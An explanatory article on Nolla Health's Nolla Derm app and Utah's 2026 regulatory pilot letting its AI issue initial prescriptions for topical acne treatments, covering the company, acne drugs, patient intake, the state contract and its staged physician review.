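# Nolla Health, the Nolla Derm app and the claim to be the first end-to-end AI doctor

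## Nolla Health, acne and prescriptions: the background

Nolla Health is a New York startup that treats acne through a smartphone app, Nolla Derm. On 5 October 2026 it announced that Utah had authorised a one-year pilot in which the app's AI can issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. An initial prescription is the first one a patient receives of a medicine for a given condition. Luis Wenus, the company's co-founder and chief executive, called the app the first end-to-end AI doctor.

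The company also said that no other US state regulator had authorised an AI to do this (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The pilot takes only patients with mild to moderate acne, and severe or complicated cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

### The company

The company behind the app, Magic Health, Inc., does business as Nolla Health together with a subsidiary, Magic Health Services, LLC. Both names appear on the contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company started in Norway and has its headquarters in New York, though ABC News mistakenly called it a Utah company.

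Wenus, Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger launched it there in 2024, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). Wenus came from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and digital identity project, where he was the first employee to work on bringing the product to market. Soenksen had spent ten years on AI models of skin disease at MIT, Johns Hopkins and Harvard's Wyss Institute, as the venture capital firm General Catalyst wrote in *Seeding the Future with Nolla Health* (2025). Geiger had been a senior software engineer at Apple, where he worked on iMessage and FaceTime, according to the recruitment site Standout. Neither General Catalyst nor Standout credits any of the three with a medical degree. (One company database, Nordic9's *Nolla Health (private company)*, has Wenus founding the firm with a sibling, Siegfried. General Catalyst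 interviewed the founders and names Soenksen, so the database entry is probably wrong.)

In Norway the company ran two apps, one to screen for skin cancer and one to treat acne. When it entered the American market on 18 September 2025, Nolla Health (2025) said in its press release that it had treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, "catching thousands of serious skin conditions". The patient figure has been repeated since, and it is easy to misread as the number of people treated for acne. General Catalyst, which had every reason to present the company favourably, wrote on the same day that the cancer app had identified thousands of potentially dangerous lesions and the acne app had given treatment plans to "hundreds of patients". The company's Norwegian experience of prescribing for acne was therefore perhaps a hundredth of the headline figure. Many suspicious moles also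 turn out to be harmless, so a potentially dangerous lesion is not necessarily a serious skin condition. The company may also have counted app users as patients. It drew "over 55,000 users", according to a summary of a trade-press article on the jobs site Simplify's *Nolla Health* page, and someone who photographs a mole once is hardly a patient under treatment.

General Catalyst led the $4.5 million seed round (a startup's first substantial outside investment) that paid for the American launch. SNÖ Ventures and Diede van Lamoen, the founder of the health technology company Commure, also invested. The acne service opened in more than 40 states at $59 a month, and Nolla Health described it as "clinician-reviewed treatment plans prescribed asynchronously". In asynchronous care, the patient sends photographs and answers, and a clinician reviews them later and decides on treatment. Ostertag (2025)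 reported in *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* that the fee also covered daily skin scans and the medicines. A pharmacy compounded the medicines (mixed them to order for each patient), and Nolla posted them to the patient's home. The price seems to have varied. The App Store page for the older app, Nolla Health's *Nolla Acne*, lists a monthly treatment plan at $29.99 and weekly plans from $3.99 to $9.99, without dates.

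Throughout 2025, a human prescribed the treatments. "Our clinicians prescribe only evidence-based treatments", Nolla Health told App Store customers. In an announcement, its investor General Catalyst was already calling the company "a vertically integrated AI doctor" and promising, in one sentence, both "clinician-in-the-loop oversight" and "a fully automated care experience", which cannot both be true of the same prescription. In an interview that General Catalyst published with the announcement, the founders said they would obtain "FDA certifications" for their systems as these became more autonomous. The FDA is the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices.

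The company remained small, with between one and ten employees according to *Nolla Health*, a jobs page run by its investor General Catalyst. On 17 August, seven weeks before the Utah announcement, Nolla Health (2026) announced that Zaid Fadul had joined Omar Badri and Michael Mina on its medical advisory board, and that two other doctors, Michael Ednie and Michael Policastro, would provide clinical oversight. Fadul founded and runs a medical practice, Bespoke Concierge MD, where Ednie works for him as chief medical officer. The company said the group's expertise covered military, family and emergency medicine, nutrition, toxicology and preventative care. It did not list dermatology, though it also did not give Badri's or Mina's specialties. Ednie said in the release that "physician oversight of the system is essential". The Utah pilot moves in stages towards a system that doctors oversee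 without approving each prescription.

### What acne is and how doctors grade it

Nolla Health explained its choice of disease with the slogan "Medically, acne is a solved problem." There is some truth in this, since doctors understand acne fairly well and have effective drugs for it. Most of the difficulty lies in matching the drug to the patient and getting the patient to keep using it.

Acne is a disease of the hair follicle and the gland that feeds oil into it. From puberty onwards, hormones, chiefly androgens, make the gland produce more oil. The cells that line the follicle, which normally shed and wash out, stick together and form a plug. If the plug stays under the surface, it makes a whitehead; if the follicle is open, the top of the plug darkens in the air and makes a blackhead. Doctors call both comedones. *Cutibacterium acnes*, a bacterium that lives on nearly everyone's skin,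 multiplies in the trapped oil, and the immune system reacts. This causes inflamed spots, which can be small red bumps (papules), bumps with pus in them (pustules) or painful lumps deeper in the skin (nodules). Deep inflammation is most likely to leave scars. Nolla Health cites a figure of up to 50 million Americans affected by acne each year.

Doctors use several scales to grade the severity of acne. A common one in American drug trials is the Investigator's Global Assessment, in which a doctor looks at the whole face and picks a grade from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). Mild acne, grade 2, means some comedones and no more than a few papules or pustules. Moderate acne means many comedones and some inflamed spots, with at most one small nodule. In severe acne, inflamed spots cover much of the face and there may be several nodules. Because the grades are defined with words such as "some" and "many",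 two competent doctors can grade the same face differently.

When choosing a treatment, doctors consider the acne's grade, whether it is leaving scars, whether earlier treatments have failed and how much distress it causes. A patient with fairly few spots but fresh scars may need stronger drugs than someone with the same number of spots and no scars.

### The drugs

Treatment for mild and moderate acne usually starts with topical medicines, which are applied to the skin. Each class of these medicines acts on a different part of the process that causes acne.

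| Class | Examples | What it does | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinoids | Tretinoin, adapalene, tazarotene | Stop follicle cells from sticking together, so fewer plugs form; calm inflammation | Dryness, peeling and stinging, worst in the first weeks; doctors generally avoid them in pregnancy |
| Benzoyl peroxide | Many washes and gels | Kills the bacterium without breeding resistance | Irritates skin and bleaches fabric |
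| Antibiotics | Clindamycin, erythromycin | Reduce bacteria and inflammation | Bacteria become resistant if patients use them alone |
| Azelaic acid | Creams and gels | Unplugs follicles, acts against bacteria and fades dark marks | Stinging and itching |
| Androgen blockers | Clascoterone | Block the hormonal signal to the oil gland | Local irritation; a newer drug with a shorter record |

Doctors commonly combine drug classes, such as a retinoid with benzoyl peroxide, because the two treat different causes of acne. They pair an antibiotic with benzoyl peroxide to limit bacterial resistance. Results take about two to three months, and irritation starts well before the benefit, so many patients give up early. American adults can buy benzoyl peroxide and low-strength adapalene without a prescription.

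Oral acne drugs need closer supervision than creams, mainly because they reach the whole body, while a cream acts mostly where the patient puts it and little of it enters the bloodstream. Oral antibiotics such as doxycycline can upset the stomach and make skin burn easily in the sun, and doctors keep the courses short to limit antibiotic resistance. Combined contraceptive pills, which help some women with acne, raise the risk of blood clots, so the prescriber has to know about smoking, blood pressure and certain kinds of migraine. Spironolactone, another hormonal treatment, can raise potassium in the blood and could harm a male fetus.

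Isotretinoin is an oral retinoid that shrinks the oil glands, and a single course of several months often clears severe acne permanently. It also causes severe birth defects, so doctors in the United States can prescribe it only through iPLEDGE, a federal safety programme in which the prescriber, pharmacy and patient must all register. Patients who could become pregnant must also take pregnancy tests. Doctors order blood tests to check liver function and fat levels, and watch for changes in mood.

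Nolla's AI does not handle oral drugs. Fadul told the Utah broadcaster KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that medicines that are not topical go to the company's human clinicians. On its blog, quoted by ABC News, the company defends starting with acne by calling its treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". This is a fair description of the topical drugs but would be a poor one of isotretinoin.

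### Who may prescribe

Federal law determines which medicines need a prescription, and the states decide through licensing who may write one. Physicians can prescribe in every state, and so can nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though some states require them to work under or alongside a physician. Dentists can prescribe within narrower limits, as can pharmacists and optometrists in some states. A clinician who treats by telehealth generally needs a licence, or some other permission, in the state where the patient is, which is why a company such as Nolla reports its reach as the number of states where it operates.

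Licensing makes a doctor personally accountable for prescriptions, because a state board can investigate a doctor who wrote a bad one and suspend or revoke the licence. Software holds no licence, so Utah accommodated Nolla's AI through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes named state rules for one company's AI product for a limited, supervised period.

Utah had used the same kind of contract before for renewals, which are further supplies of a medicine that the patient already has on prescription. The state announced that programme in January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Under the programme, an AI from Doctronic, another New York startup, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It covered 190 commonly prescribed drugs, and the news site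 Axios headlined its report *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Nine months later Nolla announced a national first of its own, and both claims can be true only because a renewal is different from an initial prescription.

Renewing a prescription takes fewer decisions than writing the first one. When a patient asks for a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it. The remaining question is whether anything has changed, such as a new side effect or another medicine that interacts with the old one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls this work "routine, guideline-based". Whoever writes an initial prescription must first work out whether the patient has acne or something that can look much the same, such as rosacea or an infection of the follicles, because a wrong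 diagnosis makes the later decisions useless. The prescriber then has to judge how bad the acne is, check whether the patient is pregnant or allergic to an ingredient, and decide which of several reasonable drugs suits the patient's skin.

A renewal can be more dangerous than an initial prescription. Renewing a heart drug for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail can do far more damage than giving an acne gel to someone with rosacea. In October, Utah newly allowed an AI to make the wider judgement that an initial prescription requires, for a set of drugs that seldom do serious harm.

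### Why people wait for a dermatologist

Nolla Health presents its service as a solution to long waits for dermatology care. In its 2025 release, the company said Americans wait an average of 36 days to see a dermatologist, but it did not name a source. Waits also differ considerably between large cities and rural counties, which a national average doesn't show.

This is because dermatologists are few and cluster in and around cities. Training one takes years after medical school, and programmes have limited places. Dermatologists also see more skin cancer as the population ages, and they spend some of their hours on cosmetic work. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, described the state's interest more broadly, telling KSL that "we have a shortage of workers", with long waits and high prices. Fadul argued in the same report that dermatologists busy with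 basic acne have less time for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers.

But the 36-day wait is for a dermatologist, and most people with mild or moderate acne do not need one. A family doctor, a paediatrician or a nurse practitioner can prescribe every topical drug in the table above, and telehealth services routinely do so. Nolla ran such a service in 2025, with human clinicians doing the prescribing. Its patients could get a diagnosis and a prescription "within hours", Ostertag reported, so most of the wait had gone before the AI was allowed to prescribe.

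The AI can still save clinicians' time, and with it some of the cost. Nolla Health said it had already cut clinician time per patient in Norway to a tenth, but did not explain how it measured this. If the figure is right, only a few minutes of clinician time per patient were left to remove, and those minutes included the decision to prescribe.

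## How Nolla Derm takes a patient from intake to prescription

In the Utah pilot, patients complete intake alone on a phone, and software chooses the treatment, which Nolla's clinicians would have done in 2025. Nolla Health described the steps in a blog post quoted by ABC News, and Fadul repeated them to KSL. The patient downloads Nolla Derm, proves who they are, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face. The company says this takes about 10 to 15 minutes and produces "a personalized treatment plan and, if appropriate, an initial prescription".

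### Signing up

The pilot accepts Utah residents aged 18 and over, which excludes most teenagers, the group in which acne is most common. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to lower the age limit to 13 if the data support it. Among adults, acne is more common in women than in men, so many of the pilot's patients could become pregnant during treatment. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoids during pregnancy.

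The identity check ties the prescription to a real name. It can also confirm age and address if the app asks for a driving licence or similar document, though the launch coverage doesn't describe the method. An identity document can't show that the person who signed up is the person in the scan unless the app compares the two faces. Without that comparison, a 16-year-old could get through with an older sister's help.

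Next the patient gives informed consent, which means agreeing to a treatment after learning its risks and the alternatives. The patient also needs to know that software picks the drug and, for patients after the first 100, that no doctor reviews the choice before the prescription goes out. Nolla Health's contract with the Utah Department of Commerce required it to send its user terms to the state for review before launch. Those terms may not disclaim the company's liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

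Patients submit their medical history and photos of their faces. The contract forbids Nolla Health to sell, lease or transfer user data, including "derived metadata", with exceptions for pharmacies, treating clinicians, hosting companies, the state and its auditors, legal demands, and anyone the patient names. On the App Store page for its older app, Nolla Acne, Nolla Health discloses that it may use identifiers and usage data to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Such tracking usually involves sharing data with advertisers, which would be hard to reconcile with the contract if Nolla Derm did it too.

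### The questionnaire and the face scan

The questionnaire collects basic health information, including family history, according to KSL. Family history is useful because people whose parents had severe acne are more likely to develop it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a report on a news site for cancer doctors, describes the software's inputs as facial images and "structured clinical data". Structured data are answers in fixed fields, such as tick boxes and menus, which a simple rule can act on without interpreting anything. For example, if a patient ticks an allergy to benzoyl peroxide, a rule can remove every treatment that contains it.

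But a form collects only the answers to its own questions. Suppose a patient's spots appeared a week after she started putting a steroid cream on her face for eczema. Steroid creams can cause a rash that looks like acne, and a doctor who knew about the cream would probably stop it first. If the form has no question about recent creams, the software won't have that information. The answers also come entirely from the patient, and neither Fadul nor the company's post mentions a link to medical records. A doctor on a video call relies on the patient's word too, but can press a hesitant patient for more.

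Nolla Health describes a "quick five-angle face scan", while KSL describes photographs that the patient takes in different lighting. Both are probably describing the same set of ordinary phone pictures. Several angles help because a picture from the front barely shows the jawline and temples, and adult acne often appears along the jaw. Light from the side casts small shadows that make raised spots and pitted scars easier to see. The software then analyses the pictures and maps the patient's skin.

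A face scan leaves out the back and chest, where many people with facial acne also have spots. A camera also can't press on a lump to find out how deep it goes. No clinician sees the patient during these steps unless the patient asks for one. The app lets them write to a licensed doctor whenever they like, and the company doesn't charge extra for this.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The software has to use the pictures and answers to make the judgements that any initial prescription requires, starting with the diagnosis. Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, reported that the app diagnoses acne, but how much diagnosing it does is less clear. Most people who download an acne app already believe they have acne, and the software could either check whether they are right or assume so and only grade the spots. If it only grades the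 spots, someone with rosacea would get an acne cream, whereas software that checked the diagnosis might turn them away.

The company's phrase "if appropriate" implies that some patients receive a plan but no prescription. That plan might be skincare advice and nonprescription products, or a referral to a clinician.

The main design choice concerns the treatment itself. According to Nolla Health, the AI cannot write open-ended prescriptions or improvise. It can only select a preapproved treatment pathway, a fixed option that clinicians set in advance. One pathway might be adapalene gel at night and a benzoyl peroxide wash in the morning, for moderate acne in a patient with no allergies. (This pathway is made up to show the idea.)

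The AI either chooses an option from a fixed list or passes the patient to a human. Doctors can read every option before the first patient arrives, which would be impossible with a chatbot free to prescribe any drug at any dose, including combinations nobody had thought to forbid. The list also limits the harm from a bad choice, because the worst prescription the AI can issue is the least suitable cream or gel on it.

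The cap does nothing to make the choice correct, and several kinds of error remain.

| Error | Does the fixed list prevent it? | What might catch it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| An oral drug or other unlisted medicine | Yes | A pharmacist |
| An invented strength or dose | Yes, if each pathway fixes the dose | A pharmacist |
| Rosacea or an infection taken for acne | No | A reviewing physician, or a patient who gets worse |
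| Severe acne graded as moderate | No | A reviewing physician, or slow progress at follow-up |
| A missed pregnancy or allergy | No | The patient, or a pharmacist who knows the patient |
| A poor choice among the listed treatments | No | Follow-up |

How much a wrong diagnosis matters depends on which pathway the software picks. Rosacea causes redness, usually on the nose and cheeks. A draft drug review for the Oregon Health Plan, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, includes azelaic acid among rosacea treatments, and MassHealth, the equivalent programme in Massachusetts, lists azelaic acid gel as an approved rosacea drug. A misdiagnosed patient with rosacea could therefore still get a suitable medicine if the software picked azelaic acid, but tretinoin would probably make their face redder and more painful.

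Nolla Health probably can't extend the list on its own. The contract limits it to the services in its proposal to the state, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company says that practising physicians and dermatologists from outside the company reviewed the programme's design before the state approved it, though ASCO AI in Oncology's report does not name them. Fadul presented the programme as the opposite of "AI in medicine that nobody can control", which is fair as far as the choice of drug goes.

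### Prescription, pharmacy and follow-up

For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before the patient sees it. After that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and physicians review them afterward, at first all of them and later a sample. Vaidya (2026) wrote in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah's three new pilots, including Nolla's, could ultimately supply care plans and medicines without human review.

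KSL reported that prescriptions can go directly to patients or to a local pharmacy. "Directly to patients" may mean that Nolla still posts medicines to people's homes, as it did in 2025. Either way, a pharmacist normally handles the medicine, and in the later stages the pharmacist may be the first human involved in the patient's treatment.

Pharmacists check prescriptions for allergies and for interactions with other drugs, and a local pharmacist may have years of the patient's records. But the contract lets Nolla Health give pharmacies only the data they need to fill the prescription, so the pharmacist would see the drug and the directions but probably not the pictures. That may be enough to spot an allergy, but it doesn't help the pharmacist catch a wrong diagnosis.

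Treatment then continues with weekly check-ins. Fadul told KSL that patients who do well carry on, and those who don't "get bumped up to one of our clinicians". Most acne patients have far less contact than this, since a dermatologist typically wants to see them again after two or three months. Acne creams take about that long to work, so it's hard to tell from the early check-ins whether treatment is succeeding, but they can catch the irritation that leads many people to give up. If the check-ins keep patients using their cream, they may do more good than the AI's choice of cream.

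Patients can also seek help themselves by messaging a physician or through telehealth, which Fadul said is available around the clock. This works well for problems the patient recognises. But a patient with undiagnosed rosacea whose face burns after a week of tretinoin may mistake the burning for the normal irritation described in the drug's leaflet, and wait to seek help.

The pilot also covers renewals of topical treatments, for which the software can draw on the patient's answers at the weekly check-ins.

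### An invented patient

Dana and the treatment choices in her case are invented. She is 27 and lives in Provo. She has blackheads across her forehead, about fifteen inflamed spots on her cheeks and jaw, and one small nodule. A doctor would call this moderate acne.

Dana downloads Nolla Derm, verifies her identity and gives consent. In the questionnaire she reports no allergies, no other medicines and no pregnancy, and says her father has acne scars. She scans her face from five angles. The software recognises acne, grades it as moderate, finds nothing that rules out a drug, and selects a pathway of adapalene gel at night and benzoyl peroxide in the morning. If Dana is the 40th patient, a doctor must approve the prescription before it goes to her pharmacy. If she is the 400th, it goes straight there and a doctor reviews the case afterwards.

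In the second week her skin peels. She reports this at her check-in and messages a physician, who tells her to use the gel every other night. By the twelfth week she has half as many spots, and the AI renews her prescription.

Suppose Dana reports in the questionnaire that she is pregnant. Nolla Health and reporters have publicised limits concerning age, residence, severe acne and oral medicines, but none concerning pregnancy. A pregnancy rule would belong in the contract's safety protocol. A careful clinician would drop the adapalene and might choose azelaic acid, which doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy. The software could do the same by selecting a pathway without a retinoid, or it could pass her to a clinician.

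An error here would be far less dangerous than one with isotretinoin, which the AI can't prescribe, but a careful prescriber would still want to avoid it.

A pregnancy that begins during treatment is a harder case. If Dana gets a positive test in the sixth week, the software can't take it into account until she reports it. If each weekly check-in included a question about pregnancy, she would be prompted to report it within days. Otherwise, her safety depends on her remembering that a face cream might matter, and then messaging a physician or asking her pharmacist.

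If Dana has severe nodules instead, she goes to a human doctor under a published rule. She may well need isotretinoin, which MassHealth lists for severe nodular acne that has not responded to other treatment.

The software must first recognise the acne as severe, which it may fail to do because a deep nodule can look like a faint swelling in a photograph. If it grades Dana's acne as moderate, she gets a cream, improves little, and reaches a clinician weeks or months later, by which time the inflammation may have left scars. A physician reviewing the same photographs might miss the nodules too.

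### What the patient pays

Nolla Health advertises treatment "from $4.99 a month" and calls this a discounted rate in its post. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also gave it as a starting price. "From" suggests that some patients pay more, but the launch coverage doesn't give any higher price, the full price without the discount, or the date the discount ends. Someone who signs up for months of treatment therefore can't tell what the later months will cost.

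The subscription probably does not include the medicine, at least for patients who use a local pharmacy. The company promises in its post that the app "will prescribe" treatment from $4.99, but does not mention supplying it. Patients normally pay for their medicine at the pharmacy, with or without insurance. Some common acne drugs are cheap generics, but even these could cost more than the subscription.

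This makes the price of $4.99 a month hard to compare with what Nolla charged before. The American service cost $59 a month when it opened in 2025, but that included the medicines and a clinician's decision to prescribe them. The older app's App Store prices fall between the two, and its cheapest weekly plan comes to about $17 a month.

At the Utah rate, the first 100 patients would bring in a total of $499 a month. From that, the company would have to pay physicians to approve every prescription and answer messages, and clinicians to staff a telehealth service day and night. Investors are almost certainly covering most of the cost for now, so the price is a poor guide to what AI prescribing would cost as a business. This matters because Nolla Health presents the app as an answer to the expense of seeing a dermatologist.

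Nolla could also earn money from the medicines or through arrangements with pharmacies, which would give it a financial interest in what the AI prescribes. The contract does not forbid such arrangements outright. If the company advertises a particular product to a Utah patient, it must label the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it.

### Undisclosed technical details

In its public statements about the launch, Nolla Health describes the software's inputs and outputs but says very little about how it gets from one to the other. It has not named the model or explained what kind it is. A single model might assess the pictures and select the pathway, or an image model might grade the acne and a simple set of rules might then select the pathway. Rules would be much easier for a doctor to check. The company also hasn't said whether it will change the model during the year.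 If it does, the results from the first 100 patients may not apply to the version used for later patients.

The training data matter because a model tends to do best on faces like those it was trained on. Nolla's first customers were in Norway, where most people have light skin. Inflamed spots look red on light skin but can look brown or purple on dark skin. If the company trained its model mainly on Norwegian pictures, it would need to test the model separately on darker skin. Nolla has not said where its pictures came from or how many show dark skin.

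Nolla Health has not published error rates either. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations. Neither figure measures how often the software misidentifies another disease as acne, grades severe acne as moderate or misses a reason to avoid a drug.

The share of patients the AI refers to a clinician is also missing. If it referred half of them, it could be very safe but save little work. Cutting referrals to one in fifty would save much more, but the AI would then have to be right about nearly everyone.

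## What Utah's agreement allows and requires

A contract with two state agencies allows Nolla Health to let software prescribe in Utah. The contract, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published, relaxes certain state rules for twelve months, and only for the service Nolla described in its application. Schedule A sets out the relief, and Schedule B contains Nolla's final proposal, including its safety protocol. Nolla and the state have both described the protocol publicly, and their descriptions mostly agree.

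### The state's testing programme

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) set up a "learning laboratory", which the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs and presents to companies as an AI Sandbox. A company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can ask the Office to relax that rule temporarily. The Office monitors the results and advises legislators on whether to change the rule for everyone. Boyd, its director, told KSL that the state lets a company operate "kind of different from the normal regulations for a little while" and then judges whether that could be beneficial.

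To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor the risks, and a suitably limited scale. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". The company doesn't have to prove that the benefits are real or that they outweigh the risks. This is a low bar, but requiring proof of benefit first would leave little to test.

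The Office can't relax a rule unless the agency that enforces it also signs the agreement. In Nolla's case, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary are jointly responsible for the company's obligations under the agreement, so neither can leave them to the other.

Before signing an agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sends a clinical proposal to independent clinicians and an advisory network, and then to a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This may be the outside review that Nolla Health has advertised. Most applicants then go through several rounds of revisions. The company also gives the Office a working version of the product to test and "red-team" (deliberately try to make it fail), according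 to the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. If the product includes generative AI, the company must also hand over the test cases from its own red-teaming.

In October 2026 Utah announced that it would also bring in outside evaluators. Stevens (2026) reported this in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* the day Nolla announced its pilot. The Office says these evaluators will vet new proposals "moving forward", so they probably did not vet Nolla's.

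### Which rules the state relaxed

The Division enforces Utah's licensing laws, so the relief it granted Nolla must concern those laws or the rules made under them. Under another contract in the programme, Legion Health runs a pilot in which an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The state waived certain enforcement actions by the Division over that use of AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Nolla's relief probably works the same way, with the Division agreeing not to penalise the company for letting software issue a prescription.

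Under the contract, if the AI physically harms a patient, the patient, third parties and every state body except the Division can still pursue Nolla under any law that the state has not expressly waived. All other federal, state and local laws still apply, including those passed during the pilot. If a new law makes part of the contract unenforceable, the Office can require the parties to amend the contract, which ends if they can't agree. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the agreement does not settle whether the app needs FDA clearance.

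The Office says that every prescription in its pilots goes out under the licence and NPI (the federal identification number of a health care provider) of a supervising physician, who is the "prescriber of record". This doctor formally prescribes Nolla's creams, but once the pilot leaves its first stage, they might not look at a patient's case until after the prescription has gone out. The arrangement resembles a standing order, in which a doctor authorises pharmacists in advance to give a vaccine to anyone who meets set criteria, except that a pharmacist also holds a licence and can refuse.

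The Office assures the public that where an agreement covers diagnosis, a licensed clinician "reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". Further down, the same page shows that for Nolla this is true only of the first 100 patients.

### What the AI may treat

Utah has authorised the AI to "diagnose and treat low-acuity acne" with topical drugs from an agreed list. The company's description left it unclear whether the software checks that a patient has acne or only grades the spots. The state's wording suggests it does both.

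The Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of the permitted drugs. It does not mention benzoyl peroxide, the drug usually paired with clindamycin, but the list is not exhaustive. The AI may not order any oral drug, including isotretinoin and hormonal treatments. No pilot in the programme covers controlled substances.

The software must also turn away certain patients or pass them to a human. These are:

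- anyone under 18
- anyone with severe acne or the deep, lumpy kind that doctors call nodulocystic
- anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding
- anyone with organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs

The severity cut-off is a score above 3.5 on the Investigator's Global Assessment. The scale uses whole grades, but a cut-off of 3.5 would make sense if the software calculates a score with decimals, and Sunil, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the app generates an "acne severity score". Moderate acne is grade 3, so someone exactly halfway between moderate and severe could still get a prescription from the AI.

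If Dana, the invented patient, reports a pregnancy in the questionnaire, the pregnancy rule requires the software to stop. It can't switch her to azelaic acid by itself, so a clinician would have to make that choice.

The Office calls these rules "hard stops" and expects them to be deterministic, meaning that the same information always produces the same result. Deterministic rules are easy to check, but they work only if the information they receive is accurate and complete. If Dana doesn't know that she is pregnant, the pregnancy rule won't be triggered. The severity rule is even weaker because it uses a score from the same software whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

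Fadul told KSL that the company is exploring birth control. He also hopes to lower the age limit. Either change would require an amendment or a new contract.

The Office has made such amendments to Doctronic's renewal pilot, and they made it stricter. Under the original terms, the pilot would move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Office later changed this to 250 for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The terms that Nolla published in October may also change before its pilot ends.

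### The company's duties

Nolla may not use its terms of service to "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This wording is stronger than the Office's summary, in which companies give up only the right to disclaim liability "broadly". The agreement's wording does not mention financial loss or arbitration, the private process that many American companies make customers use instead of going to court. An arbitration term would change where a patient could bring a claim, but a lawyer might argue that it leaves the company's liability intact.

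The Office requires each company to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure itself, meaning it pays claims out of its own money. An outside policy would protect Nolla's patients much better, because a company this small might not be able to pay a patient who sues and wins. In its public statements about the launch, Nolla doesn't say which it chose.

The contract bans Nolla from selling or transferring user data, so Nolla can't license its patients' photographs to another AI developer. The ban would not stop Nolla from training its own model on the photographs, because it covers only transfers to others. Nolla must remove identifying information from individual patients' records before sharing them for outside validation.

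The contract also requires a few security measures. Where applicable, Nolla must keep its test systems separate from its live ones and check that nobody has tampered with its software or data. It must also label advertisements to Utah users.

All these duties come under the opening phrase "Unless the Office determines otherwise in writing", so the Office could apparently excuse Nolla from one of them without the Division's signature, although changes to the proposal need everyone's signature. The Office may never use this power.

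### Permission without endorsement

The contract states that it is "a grant of regulatory mitigation only" and not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's use of AI. The Utah Code has the same rule for every company in the programme, and adds that the state is not responsible for claims or losses arising from a company's participation.

Utah approved a supervised test, but much of the public language doesn't distinguish this from approval of the product itself. ASCO AI in Oncology wrote that Nolla had "received regulatory approval", and the Utah Department of Commerce itself described its agreement with Doctronic as "the first state-approved" one of its kind. The Office runs the test partly to find out whether an AI prescriber is safe and effective, but a patient who reads that a state has approved one may well assume that officials have already found that it is.

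Nolla may publicise the pilot but may not imply in advertising, media or promotional material that Utah endorses the company or its technology. Factual statements don't count as implying endorsement, so Nolla could say "A state regulator authorised our pilot" but not "Utah trusts Nolla". The contract doesn't restrict what officials say. ASCO AI in Oncology quoted Boyd calling the pilot "a significant step forward" for access to health care, with "rigorous oversight and safety". Patients could easily take that as an endorsement.

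### The three stages

Doctors check the AI less closely as the pilot goes on. The table combines the terms from Nolla Health's blog post, as ABC News quoted them, with the Office's requirement that stage-one reviewers hold Utah licences.

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The first 100 | Up to 500 | Later patients |
| Minimum duration | Four weeks | Eight weeks | None given |
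| Who reviews | Two Utah-licensed physicians, independently | A physician | A physician |
| What they review | Every prescription | Every case | A 10% sample, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |
| When they review | Before the prescription reaches the patient | After the AI has issued it, at least weekly | After the AI has issued it, monthly |
| Conditions for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval | The same | Final stage |

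In stage one, both doctors have to approve a prescription, so either can block it. This is stricter than ordinary practice, in which one doctor prescribes and only the pharmacist checks the decision. In stage two, a physician reviews the prescription after the AI has issued it, so the review can correct an error but not prevent it. A patient with rosacea could use tretinoin for a week before a doctor saw the photographs. By stage three, nine in ten prescriptions get no doctor's review unless the patient reports a problem or the software refers the case to a doctor.

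The Office also requires a pilot to have "zero missed hard stops" before it can leave stage one, a condition that Nolla's quoted text doesn't include. A missed hard stop is a case in which a rule should have stopped the AI and didn't. The condition is useful because serious adverse events from acne creams are rare, so a pilot could easily have none and still make many mistakes. Failing to stop for a single pregnant patient would count as a missed hard stop even if she wasn't harmed. However, two doctors working from the same questionnaire as the software may not notice the miss.

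The Office also expects a pilot to meet these targets "across hundreds of cases" before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, but stage one has only 100 patients. Both statements can be true if the Office counts each renewal or change of treatment as a separate case, or if it was describing pilots of this type loosely.

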